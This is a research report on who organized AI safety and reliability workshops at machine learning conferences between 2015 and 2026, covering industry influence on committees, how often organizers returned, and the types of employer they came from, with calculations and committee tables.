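Evidence about invitations is the hardest to get, because a committee list doesn't show whether outsiders declined or were never asked. Refusals are plausible in the early years, since Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Some of the distance between safety researchers and the rest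 of machine learning was therefore chosen by people outside the community, but only the organizers' correspondence could show how much.

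## The view that companies had too much influence on the committees

A committee could recruit from well outside the safety community and still depend on the companies whose products its workshop discusses. The best evidence for this worry comes from a neighbouring field. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and as part of that comparison counts company ties among the organizers of NeurIPS workshops on ethics and fairness. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, through which tobacco companies recruited sympathetic scientists.

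### The Grey Hoodie count

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla took the organizers' names from each workshop's website and searched the web for their past and present affiliations. Over five years, every workshop but one had at least one organizer with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation. The exception, a 2018 workshop called Robust AI in Financial Services, featured four heads of AI from big banks.

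Big Tech here meant fourteen companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. Element AI was a Canadian start-up, not a large company. The Abdallas settled the list through discussions and a vote among people other than themselves. They left out Sony, Oracle and Netflix, among others, and say that adding companies could only strengthen their conclusions.

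Abdalla and Abdalla argue that organizers shape which questions get asked, so a company that controls a workshop's agenda also controls the discussion. The version of their paper published at a conference on AI and ethics (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) adds the example of a workshop that Google researchers organized on federated learning, a way to train a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. They say the workshop dealt more with keeping data confidential than with privacy as a human right. This is a mild example, since a technical workshop on that subject might well have had the same emphasis without Google.

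The published version leaves the count unchanged and gives the period as 2015 to 2019. It is more cautious elsewhere. The 2020 abstract said that Big Tech "is actively distorting" academia, while the 2021 abstract says only that it can do so. The authors added that they cannot prove intent, because no lawsuit has exposed technology companies' internal documents as lawsuits did with tobacco companies'. They believe company money distorts research whether or not anyone means it to.

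### What "at least one" can show

If a share *p* of potential workshop organizers have company ties, and a committee's *k* members are drawn independently from that group, the chance that at least one member has a tie is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 6, about 88% of committees would include someone with a tie even if companies had no say in who served. Only 7% would have a majority, four or more members, with ties.

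Estimates of company ties in AI research depend on what counts as a tie. Big Tech funded 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) found that 25% of the steering committee of FAccT, a conference on the fairness of algorithms, had ties to companies that often sponsor it. The highest figure comes from Abdalla and Abdalla, who looked up computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 148 whose histories they could establish, 84% had at some point taken Big Tech money or worked for one of the companies, even as an intern. The figure falls to 47% if the other 119 professors had no ties.

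| Basis for *p* | *p* | At least one tie among six | Four or more ties among six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers with Big Tech funding | 10% | 47% | 0.1% |
| FAccT steering committee | 25% | 82% | 4% |
| Illustration above | 30% | 88% | 7% |
| Professors, unknown histories counted as no tie | 47% | 98% | 29% |
| Professors with known histories | 84% | over 99.9% | 94% |

The first row is a rough stand-in because it counts papers rather than people. In the last row, even a majority of members with company ties is close to certain, but one summer internship ten years earlier could count as a tie.

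Committee members are not chosen at random. If company staff mostly recruited one another, company ties would be concentrated in fewer committees, and a given committee would be less likely to have at least one. That likelihood would rise if university teams each added one person from a company to look diverse, which the conferences' selection criteria now encourage.

The Abdallas do not say how many workshops they counted. With *p* = 0.3 and committees of six, the chance of finding at most one committee without a tie is 67% among ten workshops, 30% among twenty and 4% among forty. A total of forty would suggest only that ties were more common than 30%.

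A research paper can have a tie to industry without being under industry control. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that about 28% of papers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, had at least one author from industry, but under 3% had only industry authors.

The Grey Hoodie count therefore shows that ties were common, but not that companies controlled the committees. One could test for control by comparing the topics of workshops with and without tied organizers. But only one workshop in five years had no tied organizers, and bankers ran it, so there is almost nothing to compare.

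### Two early safety committees

The results for safety workshops also depend heavily on the definition of a tie. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, at NIPS 2016, had five organizers. The call for papers, Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), lists a university for each, so the company share by listed employer was zero. No company sponsored the workshop. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and two Cambridge centres funded it, so influence by safety funders is a more plausible worry here than influence by companies.

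David Duvenaud's CV, on the University of Toronto's website, lists a fellowship at Element AI from November 2016 to December 2019. Element AI is on the Abdallas' list, so by recent affiliation the workshop, held in December 2016, would count as having a Big Tech organizer. But the call for papers went out that September and submissions closed on 1 November, so the fellowship can hardly have shaped the questions in the call.

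Percy Liang of Stanford is harder to classify. In October 2016, the start-up Semantic Machines announced in *Stanford Professor Percy Liang, Developer of Google Assistant Core AI Technology* (2016) that Liang had joined its technical leadership. The firm was not on the Abdallas' list, but Microsoft bought it in 2018, as AI Frontiers' *Percy Liang Is Teaching Machines to Read* (2018) reports. Someone searching the web in 2020 might well have recorded the job as a Microsoft tie. Liang also won a Microsoft Research fellowship in 2014, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Percy Liang*, but that is funding, not employment.

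Counting Liang raises the company share from 20% to 40%. Also counting people who had co-written papers with company researchers would raise it to at least 60%, because Jacob Steinhardt had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) with researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI. The company share of the same five people can therefore range from zero to at least 60%, depending on which ties are counted.

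The conference's page for the 2017 workshop, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues), lists five organizers but not their employers. Records from nearby years list at least four of them at universities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), for example, lists David Krueger at the Université de Montréal. Duvenaud served again while still a fellow at Element AI, so at least one of the five had a tie to a company.

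Both committees count as tied to Big Tech because of one professor's side job at a start-up. If each member independently has a 30% chance of such a tie, a committee of five has an 83% chance of at least one.

### Corporate capture at FAccT

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) makes a stronger argument because it traces what a tie to a company might have affected. It uses "capture" to mean that companies' involvement leaves a conference unable to examine those companies critically. At least nine members of FAccT's steering committee and one of its executive committee listed a technology firm as their affiliation.

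Their main example is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Christo Wilson's team at Northeastern University audited the software, and Pymetrics funded the audit and set its limits. Four of the eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The audit found that the software met a US guideline under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. Young and colleagues call this a very narrow account of fairness. They doubt that the team would have submitted the paper if the results had gone against the company, which later advertised its product as "independently audited".

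Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Young and colleagues do not show that Wilson influenced the decision or that the audit's results were wrong, and the published paper disclosed the funding. But anonymous review may have hidden these ties from the reviewers. A count of listed employers would also miss the problem, because Wilson worked for a university.

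Young and colleagues want a field-wide registry of research funding, far more room for activists, and open debate in the main programme. They offer Resistance AI, a NeurIPS 2020 workshop about how AI concentrates power, as one example to follow. It accepted poems and comics. Critics could therefore get a workshop at a conference with several Big Tech sponsors, though one workshop doesn't show that it was easy. The paper discloses that Young had recently been an intern at Microsoft Research, so it would count as having a Big Tech tie by the Abdallas' measure.

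The 2023 review by Barocas and Hildebrandt is FAccT's most detailed response to such criticism. A 2021 letter of concern led to the review, which drew on Young and colleagues' paper among other sources. Companies provided 71% of the $365,000 that FAccT raised from sponsors in 2022, although the steering committee voted to turn down Google and Meta. Seven of the committee's 72 members had ties to Microsoft, including Solon Barocas, whom the review describes as having a conflict of interest.

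The review recommended that:

- no more than one member of the executive committee should come from industry;
- no more than two members of the steering committee should come from the same organization;
- members should not vote on a sponsor that employs or funds them, or on its direct competitors;
- no sponsor should provide more than 20% of sponsorship money.

As of August 2023, these recommendations still needed the steering committee's approval. They would not have prevented the Pymetrics case, because the review covered sponsorship of the conference but not sponsored research.

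Barocas and Hildebrandt also defend taking company money. Without sponsors, FAccT would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of its essential costs in 2022, and higher fees would have kept out students and people from poorer institutions. Foundations are not fully independent either, since many depend on fortunes made in industry. A conference that relied on foundations might also take money away from civil society groups.

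### What company organizers can offer

The case for putting company staff on a committee is that they know how AI systems work in practice and can reach people and data that outsiders can't. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that only the companies have full records of how people use their models, how the models fail and how they perform in internal tests. Money isn't a reason to give company staff a seat, since companies can contribute it as sponsors.

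Critics of company influence largely accept that academics have reasons to work with companies. Abdalla and Abdalla write that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they treat as trade secrets, so academics who want to do it must expose themselves to conflicts of interest. They would prefer laws that force companies to give independent researchers access. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, also reject a complete separation of academia and industry, because collaboration gives academics data and helps their findings reach products.

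The argument for including industry staff on committees is stronger for expertise than for access to internal records. An organizer from an industry lab may know which failures matter in practice and whom to invite to discuss them. But company scientists have generally signed non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so joining a committee does not let them share those records. For a one-day workshop, expertise may be enough, and an invited speaker could supply much of it without any say over the programme.

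### Influence without a majority

Companies can influence a field without controlling its committees. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods and interests already suit it, then doesn't interfere with their work. Those scientists publish more, gain prestige and become editors and reviewers, without anyone behaving badly. In heart medicine, drug companies funded researchers whose methods tended to make certain drugs look safe, and many of those researchers became prominent. The same could happen with workshop organizers, although most of the paper's technology examples come from social media.

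Companies' influence on AI safety may show in the choice of research topics. Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities produced between 2020 and March 2025, including 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. A keyword search found that only 4% of all the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with ideas about existential risk that spread through the companies and later reached universities. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same argument in very similar words, also blaming the profit motive, but adds little new evidence.

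The universities did only slightly better, at 6%. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that 0.8% of 2,182 safety papers drew on deployed systems, whoever wrote them. So company researchers' choices can't be the only cause of the neglect. Companies may still be partly responsible, because academics can't study records that companies keep private.

*Brainrot* (2026) finds that companies' safety initiatives focus far more on harmful content and malicious users than on addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills. But Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction from the universities either.

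Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) valued companies' data and talent but questioned the rigour and neutrality of their research. One objected to the assumption that AI labs must be right because they have the best scientists. If other organizers defer to labs in this way, a single company organizer on a committee of six could have more than a sixth of the influence.

Some financial ties do not appear on a CV. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in a company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. A professor who owned such shares would still count as a university organizer, even though a workshop's subject might affect their value.

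## Whether the same people kept organizing, 2015 to 2021

A small group kept organizing safety workshops at the main machine learning conferences for only about two years. Jacob Steinhardt served on all four organizing committees in 2016 and 2017, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Adrian Weller each served on three. Of the three, only Weller organized again in 2019, and nobody from the earlier committees organized either of the 2021 workshops. Two workshop series at broader AI conferences, however, kept almost the same team from one edition to the next.

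### The committees

The table below starts with Algorithms Among Us, a 2015 NIPS symposium (not a workshop) on the societal impacts of machine learning. Its main topics were privacy, military robotics, employment and liability (Conn, 2015, *NIPS Symposium 2015*), so it doesn't strictly meet the counting rule. The table includes it because several later organizers took part and because one of its three panels was about research priorities for beneficial AI (Krakovna, 2015, *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*).

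Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild ran three times, twice at ICML and once at NIPS. The names and employers for 2016 come from Steinhardt's two calls for papers, and the workshop book from NIPS (2016) lists the same five names for the December workshop. ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) gives only surnames for the third edition, but the organizers' e-mail addresses on the final call for papers show where three of the four worked. Steinhardt used a Gmail address, so the table uses the Stanford affiliation from 2016.

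| Event | Organizers and listed employers |
|---|---|
| NIPS, December 2015: Algorithms Among Us (symposium) | Michael Osborne (Oxford), Murray Shanahan (Imperial College London), Adrian Weller (Cambridge) |
| ICML, June 2016: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State), Percy Liang (Stanford), Andrew Critch (MIRI), Jessica Taylor (MIRI), Adrian Weller (Cambridge) |
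| NIPS, December 2016: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | David Duvenaud (Toronto), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Berkeley), Percy Liang and Jacob Steinhardt (both Stanford), Adrian Weller (Cambridge) |
| ICML, August 2017: Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford in 2016), Adrian Weller (Cambridge), Smitha Milli (Berkeley) |
| NIPS, December 2017: Aligned Artificial Intelligence | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, David Duvenaud, David Krueger, Anca Dragan (no employers listed) |
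| ICLR, May 2019: Safe Machine Learning | Silvia Chiappa, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato, Ray Jiang (all DeepMind), Adrià Garriga-Alonso (Cambridge), Andrew Trask (Oxford), Christina Heinze-Deml (ETH Zürich), Adrian Weller (Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute) |
| ICLR, May 2021: Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | Xinyun Chen, Tom Goldstein, Bo Li, Ali Shafahi, Dawn Song, Cihang Xie, Ding Zhao (no employers listed) |
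| ICLR, May 2021: Robust and Reliable Machine Learning in the Real World | Mohit Bansal, Yonatan Belinkov, Kai-Wei Chang, Di Jin, Zhijing Jin, Tristan Naumann, Yanjun Qi, Aditi Raghunathan, Eric Wong (no employers listed) |

MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit in California.

The two 2021 workshops are less obvious choices than the others. *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues, gives safety and security equal weight, with the example that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians. *Robust and reliable machine learning in the real world*, by Jin, Wong and colleagues, is mainly about systems whose inputs change after training. Leaving it out would be inconsistent, because the counting rule includes reliability and Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild qualifies on that basis.

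The table has no committee for 2018 or 2020, and it may be missing one, particularly for 2020. The closest candidate for 2018 is a NeurIPS workshop that *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*, by Papernot, Steinhardt and colleagues, describes as covering attacks such as tampering with training data. It is left out because its subject is security.

### How many had served before

Carry-over, the share of a committee's members who had organized before, is easy to work out by hand with so few committees.

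| Committee | Members | Members who had served before | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2015 (symposium) | 3 | none possible | 0% |
| ICML 2016 | 6 | Weller | 17% |
| NIPS 2016 | 5 | Steinhardt, Weller, Liang | 60% |
| ICML 2017 | 4 | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller | 75% |
| NIPS 2017 | 5 | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud | 60% |
| ICLR 2019 | 8 | Weller | 13% |
| ICLR 2021, security and safety | 7 | none | 0% |
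| ICLR 2021, robust and reliable | 9 | none | 0% |

Leaving out the symposium would change only the carry-over for ICML 2016, which would fall from 17% to zero. Leaving out the ICML workshops would reduce carry-over for NIPS 2016 from 60% to 20%, because Steinhardt and Liang had organized only the ICML edition six months earlier.

The four committees of 2016 and 2017 had 20 places between them, and 11 people filled them. Three people (Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Weller) filled half. A small field could produce some of this repetition by chance. If organizers draw committees of six, five, four and five at random from a pool of *N* people, the expected number of different people is

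*N* × [1 − (1 − 6/*N*)(1 − 5/*N*)(1 − 4/*N*)(1 − 5/*N*)].

Choosing organizers at random from a pool of 30 people would give about 16 different organizers. Getting only 11 would require a pool of about 13. The NIPS 2016 workshop alone had 29 papers, which must have had more than 13 authors in total, and those authors were obvious candidates to organize. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the repetition, unless very few of them were willing to organize.

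A more ordinary explanation is that three of the four events were editions of one workshop. People who start a series tend to stay with it, and a team that has just run a workshop can reuse its proposal, reviewer list and experience. Each of the three later committees also had at least one new member, though not always from a new institution. Milli, the only new organizer at ICML 2017, used a Berkeley address, as did Hadfield-Menell.

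Weller served on five of the eight committees, more than anyone else, and was the only person to serve both before and after 2018. This may reflect how often Weller organizes workshops more than any continuity in AI safety. Weller also organized an ICML 2017 workshop on human interpretability, held the day before Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Osborne had organized three NIPS workshops before the 2015 symposium, all on statistical methods. Some academics organize many workshops, so any field that attracts them will have some repeat organizers.

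### Former organizers who came back in other roles

None of the five people who organized Aligned Artificial Intelligence in December 2017 organized Safe Machine Learning in 2019, but three of them took part in other ways. ICLR lists Hadfield-Menell as an invited speaker, Krueger presented a paper, and Steinhardt reviewed submissions.

All four members of the ICML 2017 committee took part in the 2019 workshop. Weller was an organizer, Hadfield-Menell spoke, and Steinhardt and Milli were among the 44 reviewers. At least five of the 13 people who had organized an event between 2015 and 2017 took part in the 2019 workshop, but only Weller was on its committee.

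Some of these roles are better evidence of a connected group than others. The organizers chose Hadfield-Menell to give one of three invited talks. Steinhardt and Milli were on a long list of reviewers, and anyone looking for competent reviewers would have thought of people who had run a similar workshop. Krueger had to submit a paper like everybody else, but submissions were not anonymous, so the reviewers could see who had written it.

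People also moved from participating or reviewing to organizing. Dietterich and Liang took part in the 2015 symposium before they helped organize the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, so half of that committee had been at the symposium in some capacity. Eric Wong reviewed for Safe Machine Learning in 2019 and organized a workshop in 2021. These people may have joined committees because they met organizers at an earlier event, but the organizers may equally have known them already.

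It is unclear whether Krakovna should count as a 2015 organizer. Krakovna wrote in a 2015 post about helping to organize the symposium "along with others from FLI" (the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit), but the same post lists Weller, Osborne and Shanahan as the organizers. Counting Krakovna would raise carry-over in 2019 from one in eight to two in eight.

The counting rule leaves out security workshops, which also connect some of the organizers. Steinhardt helped organize the 2018 NeurIPS security workshop. The following year, Steinhardt, Liang, Bo Li and Dawn Song were among the ten organizers of a workshop on the security and privacy of machine learning, according to the ICML workshop book (2019). Li and Song went on to organize Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems in 2021. If the sample included the security workshops, carry-over for that 2021 committee would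 rise from zero to two in seven, or 29%. So some of the people who started the safety workshops later organized security workshops with people who went on to run a safety workshop.

### From university committees to one that was half DeepMind

The committees of 2015 to 2017 consisted almost entirely of academics. Every listed employer was a university except at ICML 2016, where a third of the organizers, Critch and Taylor, came from MIRI, a safety nonprofit. Aligned Artificial Intelligence listed no employers, but at least four of its five organizers were at universities. No organizer listed an industry lab as an employer, although Duvenaud also held a fellowship at Element AI.

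At ICLR 2019, four of the eight organizers worked at DeepMind. Weller's second post, at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counts as half a person under "other". The shares were therefore 50% industry, 44% university, 6% other and 0% safety nonprofits.

This change rests on a single committee, so it doesn't establish that companies were taking over. One DeepMind organizer could have produced it by recruiting three colleagues. The 2021 workshop pages don't list employers, so they can't show whether the pattern lasted. ICLR also first held workshops on particular topics in 2019. Before then, Krakovna notes, it had a single track for workshop papers.

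Geography may explain the change in organizers as much as type of employer does. Three of the five organizers at NIPS 2016 worked at Stanford or Berkeley. Seven of the eight in 2019 worked at Oxford, Cambridge or DeepMind, which is based in London. Weller, of Cambridge, was the only one who had served before. The apparent move from universities to a company was also a move from California to England, perhaps because a different group of acquaintances took a turn.

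Another workshop at ICLR 2019, Debugging Machine Learning Models, suggests that company organizers were fairly common there. It was about finding and correcting systematic mistakes, and it isn't in the sample because its description mentions safety mainly as a reason to debug models. ICLR (2019) lists six organizers. Five were from Harvard, Cornell, MIT, Google and Microsoft Research, and the sixth, Steinhardt, was from both Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy counts as "other" because it funded many causes, so Steinhardt counts as half industry and the industry share was 2.5 out of 6, or 42%. Two workshops in one spring are too few to show a trend, but they make DeepMind's half of the other workshop's organizers look less exceptional.

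Steinhardt's entry also shows how unreliable listed employers can be. The reviewer list for Safe Machine Learning, at the same conference, lists Steinhardt at Stanford. If Steinhardt had organized both workshops, the same person would have counted as wholly academic on one committee and non-academic on the other.

### The SafeAI and AISafety series

Two other series began in 2019, SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI. Their organizers were mostly European academics and engineers who work on safety-critical systems such as cars and aircraft. SafeAI's *Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* lists five people for the first edition:

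- Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French state research institute for digital systems;
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge;
- Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool;
- José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València;
- Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the American arms and aerospace company Lockheed Martin.

Four of the five were also on the first AISafety committee that August. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu et al., 2019) also lists Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University, Freddy Lécué of the electronics and defence company Thales, Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. John McDermid of the University of York joined in 2020. Yu and Lécué had left by then, and Castillo-Effen had returned. The same eight people then ran three editions in a row.

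With so many people in common, it makes sense to treat the two series as one sample.

| Committee | Members | New members | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI, January 2019 | 5 | all five | 0% |
| AISafety, August 2019 | 8 | Yu, Lécué, Chen, Mallah | 50% |
| SafeAI, February 2020 | 8 | McDermid | 88% |
| AISafety 2020, held January 2021 | 8 | none | 100% |
| SafeAI, February 2021 | 8 | none | 100% |
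| AISafety, August 2021 | 9 | Gabriel Pedroza | 89% |

The names for AISafety 2019 and 2020 are those of the proceedings editors or preface writers. They are probably a safe substitute for a committee list, since the nine editors in 2021 were the same nine people listed as organizers in the workshop's call for papers.

Eleven people filled the 46 places on these six committees, while 36 people filled the 47 places on the eight committees at the main conferences. SafeAI and AISafety therefore kept the same organizers much more than the main-conference workshops did. A shortage of potential organizers doesn't obviously explain the difference. In *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) thank 47 reviewers who weren't organizers, from universities, research institutes and companies including Intel, Nvidia and Renault.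 Some of them could presumably have organized, though running a workshop takes far more time than reviewing a few papers.

Comparing the totals is slightly unfair, because the SafeAI and AISafety figures describe two continuing series, while the main-conference figures combine several unrelated workshops. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild is a fairer comparison. Six people filled the nine places on its second and third committees, and its carry-over was 60% and then 75%, lower than the later SafeAI and AISafety figures but not by a wide margin.

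Two of the five founding organizers, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, were already writing together in 2019 and submitting work to their own workshop. CSER's account of SafeAI 2019 lists a survey by them and two others among the four runners-up for the best paper award, and the pair also had a poster at SafeAI 2021. NeurIPS now bars organizers from submitting to their own workshops, but AAAI and IJCAI have different rules, and nothing suggests that the pair judged their own work.

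The organizers changed little, but they came from several kinds of employer. Five of the eight members of the long-serving committee worked at universities, and the other three worked at CEA LIST, Lockheed Martin and the Future of Life Institute. None of the 11 organizers worked for a company known for building the most advanced AI models, such as DeepMind or OpenAI. Lockheed Martin and Thales had a different interest in safety from those companies, because they sell equipment that has to work reliably.

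The organizers changed gradually, and the new ones already had links to the workshops or to an earlier organizer's institution. By August 2021 Espinoza had moved from CEA LIST to a European partnership that funds electronics research, and the one new organizer, Pedroza, came from CEA LIST. SafeAI's *Committees*, from a later edition, lists Pedroza, Huang, Chen and Andreas Theodorou of Umeå University, who had reviewed for SafeAI 2021, as organizers. By then four of the earlier organizers had moved to a steering committee, and Espinoza had become a reviewer.

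### How far the two groups overlapped

Nobody organized workshops in both groups between 2015 and 2021. (Xinyun Chen, who organized at ICLR 2021, and Xin Cynthia Chen of SafeAI are different people.) This is a little surprising, because the field was small and both groups ran AI safety workshops in the first half of 2019.

They did overlap in other roles. Huang of SafeAI reviewed for Safe Machine Learning at ICLR 2019, and Krakovna, who organized that workshop, reviewed for SafeAI 2021. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind reviewed for both, according to the SafeAI 2021 call for papers and ICLR's list. Ian Goodfellow spoke at both workshops in 2019. Krakovna also had a paper with three co-authors at AISafety that year, according to dblp's bibliography *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019). The oldest link is Mallah, whom Conn thanks for helping the official organizers set up the 2015 symposium.

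The groups therefore knew of each other's work and exchanged reviewers, but ran their workshops separately. This counts against the idea that one closed circle organized all the safety workshops. The evidence could also fit two fairly closed circles, at least in 2016 and 2017 for one and from 2020 for the other.

### Sponsors and committee members

Safety nonprofits and university safety centres were more visible as sponsors of the early workshops than as organizers. A sponsor may provide only money, without the control that organizers have over the programme.

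| Organization | Events sponsored | Places on committees |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 symposium | Mallah, AISafety from 2019 and SafeAI from 2020 |
| MIRI | none listed | Critch and Taylor, ICML 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | NIPS 2016 | none in the sample |
| CSER (university safety centre) | NIPS 2016, AISafety 2019 | Ó hÉigeartaigh, SafeAI and AISafety, listed under Cambridge |
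| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (university centre) | NIPS 2016 | none listed |

At NIPS 2016, none of the three sponsors in Steinhardt's call was an organizer's listed employer, but two were at Cambridge, where Weller worked. Sponsors and organizers were less clearly separate at the 2015 symposium and AISafety 2019. The Future of Life Institute was officially only a co-sponsor of the symposium, but Krakovna and Mallah helped set it up, and the call for posters was to go to the institute's grantees, among others. CSER reports that it sponsored AISafety 2019 and that Ó hÉigeartaigh was on the committee.

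None of these organizations published how much it gave or what it asked for in return, so their influence is hard to judge. A sponsor may not need a place on the committee if it already likes what the organizers plan to do, a pattern Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe for companies that fund scientists. Open Philanthropy supported Steinhardt's workshop in 2016, and by 2019 Steinhardt was listing it as an employer, though this doesn't show that it influenced the 2016 programme.

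## How the committees changed from 2022 to 2026

Most people who organized safety workshops at the main conferences after 2021 were doing it for the first time. On the 14 committees counted below, newcomers filled 104 of the 123 places. The mix of employers seems to have changed much less, although every member's employer is known for only four of the committees.

### The 2022 committee

NeurIPS lists Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini as the organizers of the 2022 Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. Steinhardt had already organized workshops in 2016 and 2017, Krakovna in 2019 and Song in 2021.

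NeurIPS doesn't list the organizers' employers, but records from nearby years put Song and Steinhardt at UC Berkeley, Krakovna at DeepMind and Carlini at Google. Hendrycks writes in *ML Safety* of having recently finished a doctorate at Berkeley and become director of the Center for AI Safety. By that count, the committee had two members from a university, two from companies and one from a safety nonprofit.

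The committee's five members came from three types of employer, but three of them had already worked with a fourth, Hendrycks. Song and Steinhardt had advised his doctorate, and Carlini and Steinhardt had co-written a 2021 paper with him on the field's open problems. Only Krakovna had neither of these links to him.

### Which committees are in the sample

Half of the committees clearly fit the counting rule because safety or reliability was their workshop's main subject. They organized the 2022 workshop and three from 2024, ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* and NeurIPS's *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* and *Safe Generative AI*. The others organized two NeurIPS workshops in 2025, *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data* and one on safe robots that NeurIPS lists for Mexico City, and ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* in 2026.

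The other half covered safety as part of a wider subject. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), for example, covers fairness and transparency as well as safety, and ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) belongs to a series on tools for overseeing AI. The table includes these workshops because they all aim to prevent harm from AI systems. A strict reading of the rule would exclude them, so the count of new and returning organizers appears below both with and without these workshops.

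The sample contains no ICML committee for 2022 or 2023, and only one from ICLR, although ICLR also held a workshop on human-AI alignment in 2025. It also lacks the 2026 Agents in the Wild committees. NeurIPS will hold its 2026 workshops from 11 to 13 December and has announced their titles but not their organizers.

In the table, a dash means that the number is unknown and a plus sign marks a minimum.

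| Date | Workshop | Organizers | University | Company | Safety nonprofit | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | NeurIPS: Machine Learning Safety | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2022 | NeurIPS: Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning | 6 | – | – | – | – | – |
| December 2023 | NeurIPS: SoLaR | 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| July 2024 | ICML: Next Generation of AI Safety | 9 | 1+ | 3+ | – | – | – |
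| December 2024 | NeurIPS: SoLaR | 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | NeurIPS: Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | 6 | – | – | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | NeurIPS: Safe Generative AI | 8 | – | – | – | – | – |
| July 2025 | ICML: Technical AI Governance | 8 | 2+ | – | – | – | 1+ |
| November 2025 | NeurIPS: Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models | 18 | – | – | – | – | – |
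| November 2025 | NeurIPS: Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems | 9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | NeurIPS: Reliable ML from Unreliable Data | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2026 | ICLR: Principled Design for Trustworthy AI | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July 2026 | ICML: Technical AI Governance Research | 2 listed | – | – | – | – | – |
| July 2026 | ICML: Trustworthy AI for Good | 16 | 12.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

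### Counting one committee in full

Trustworthy AI for Good has the most complicated row. ICML lists 16 organizers on the workshop's site. The site doesn't mark who is a student, but that doesn't matter here because students count under their university.

- Nine organizers list a single university, such as Toronto, Michigan or Harvard. Each counts as one.
- Three list two academic affiliations. David Guzman Piedrahita is at ETH Zürich and the University of Zürich, Yejin Son is at Yonsei and British Columbia, and David Lie is at Toronto and its Schwartz Reisman Institute. Both posts are of the same type, so each of them also counts as one.
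- Changling Li is at ETH Zürich and a Max Planck institute, which is a public research body rather than a university. Li counts as half university and half other.
- Terry Jingchen Zhang is at the Vector Institute, an independent AI research institute in Toronto, and counts as other.
- He (Shawn) Shuang works for Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity firm, and counts under companies. A very strict reading of "industry lab" might put Shuang under other.
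- Ettore Gran is at EuroSafeAI, which counts as a safety nonprofit on the strength of its name.

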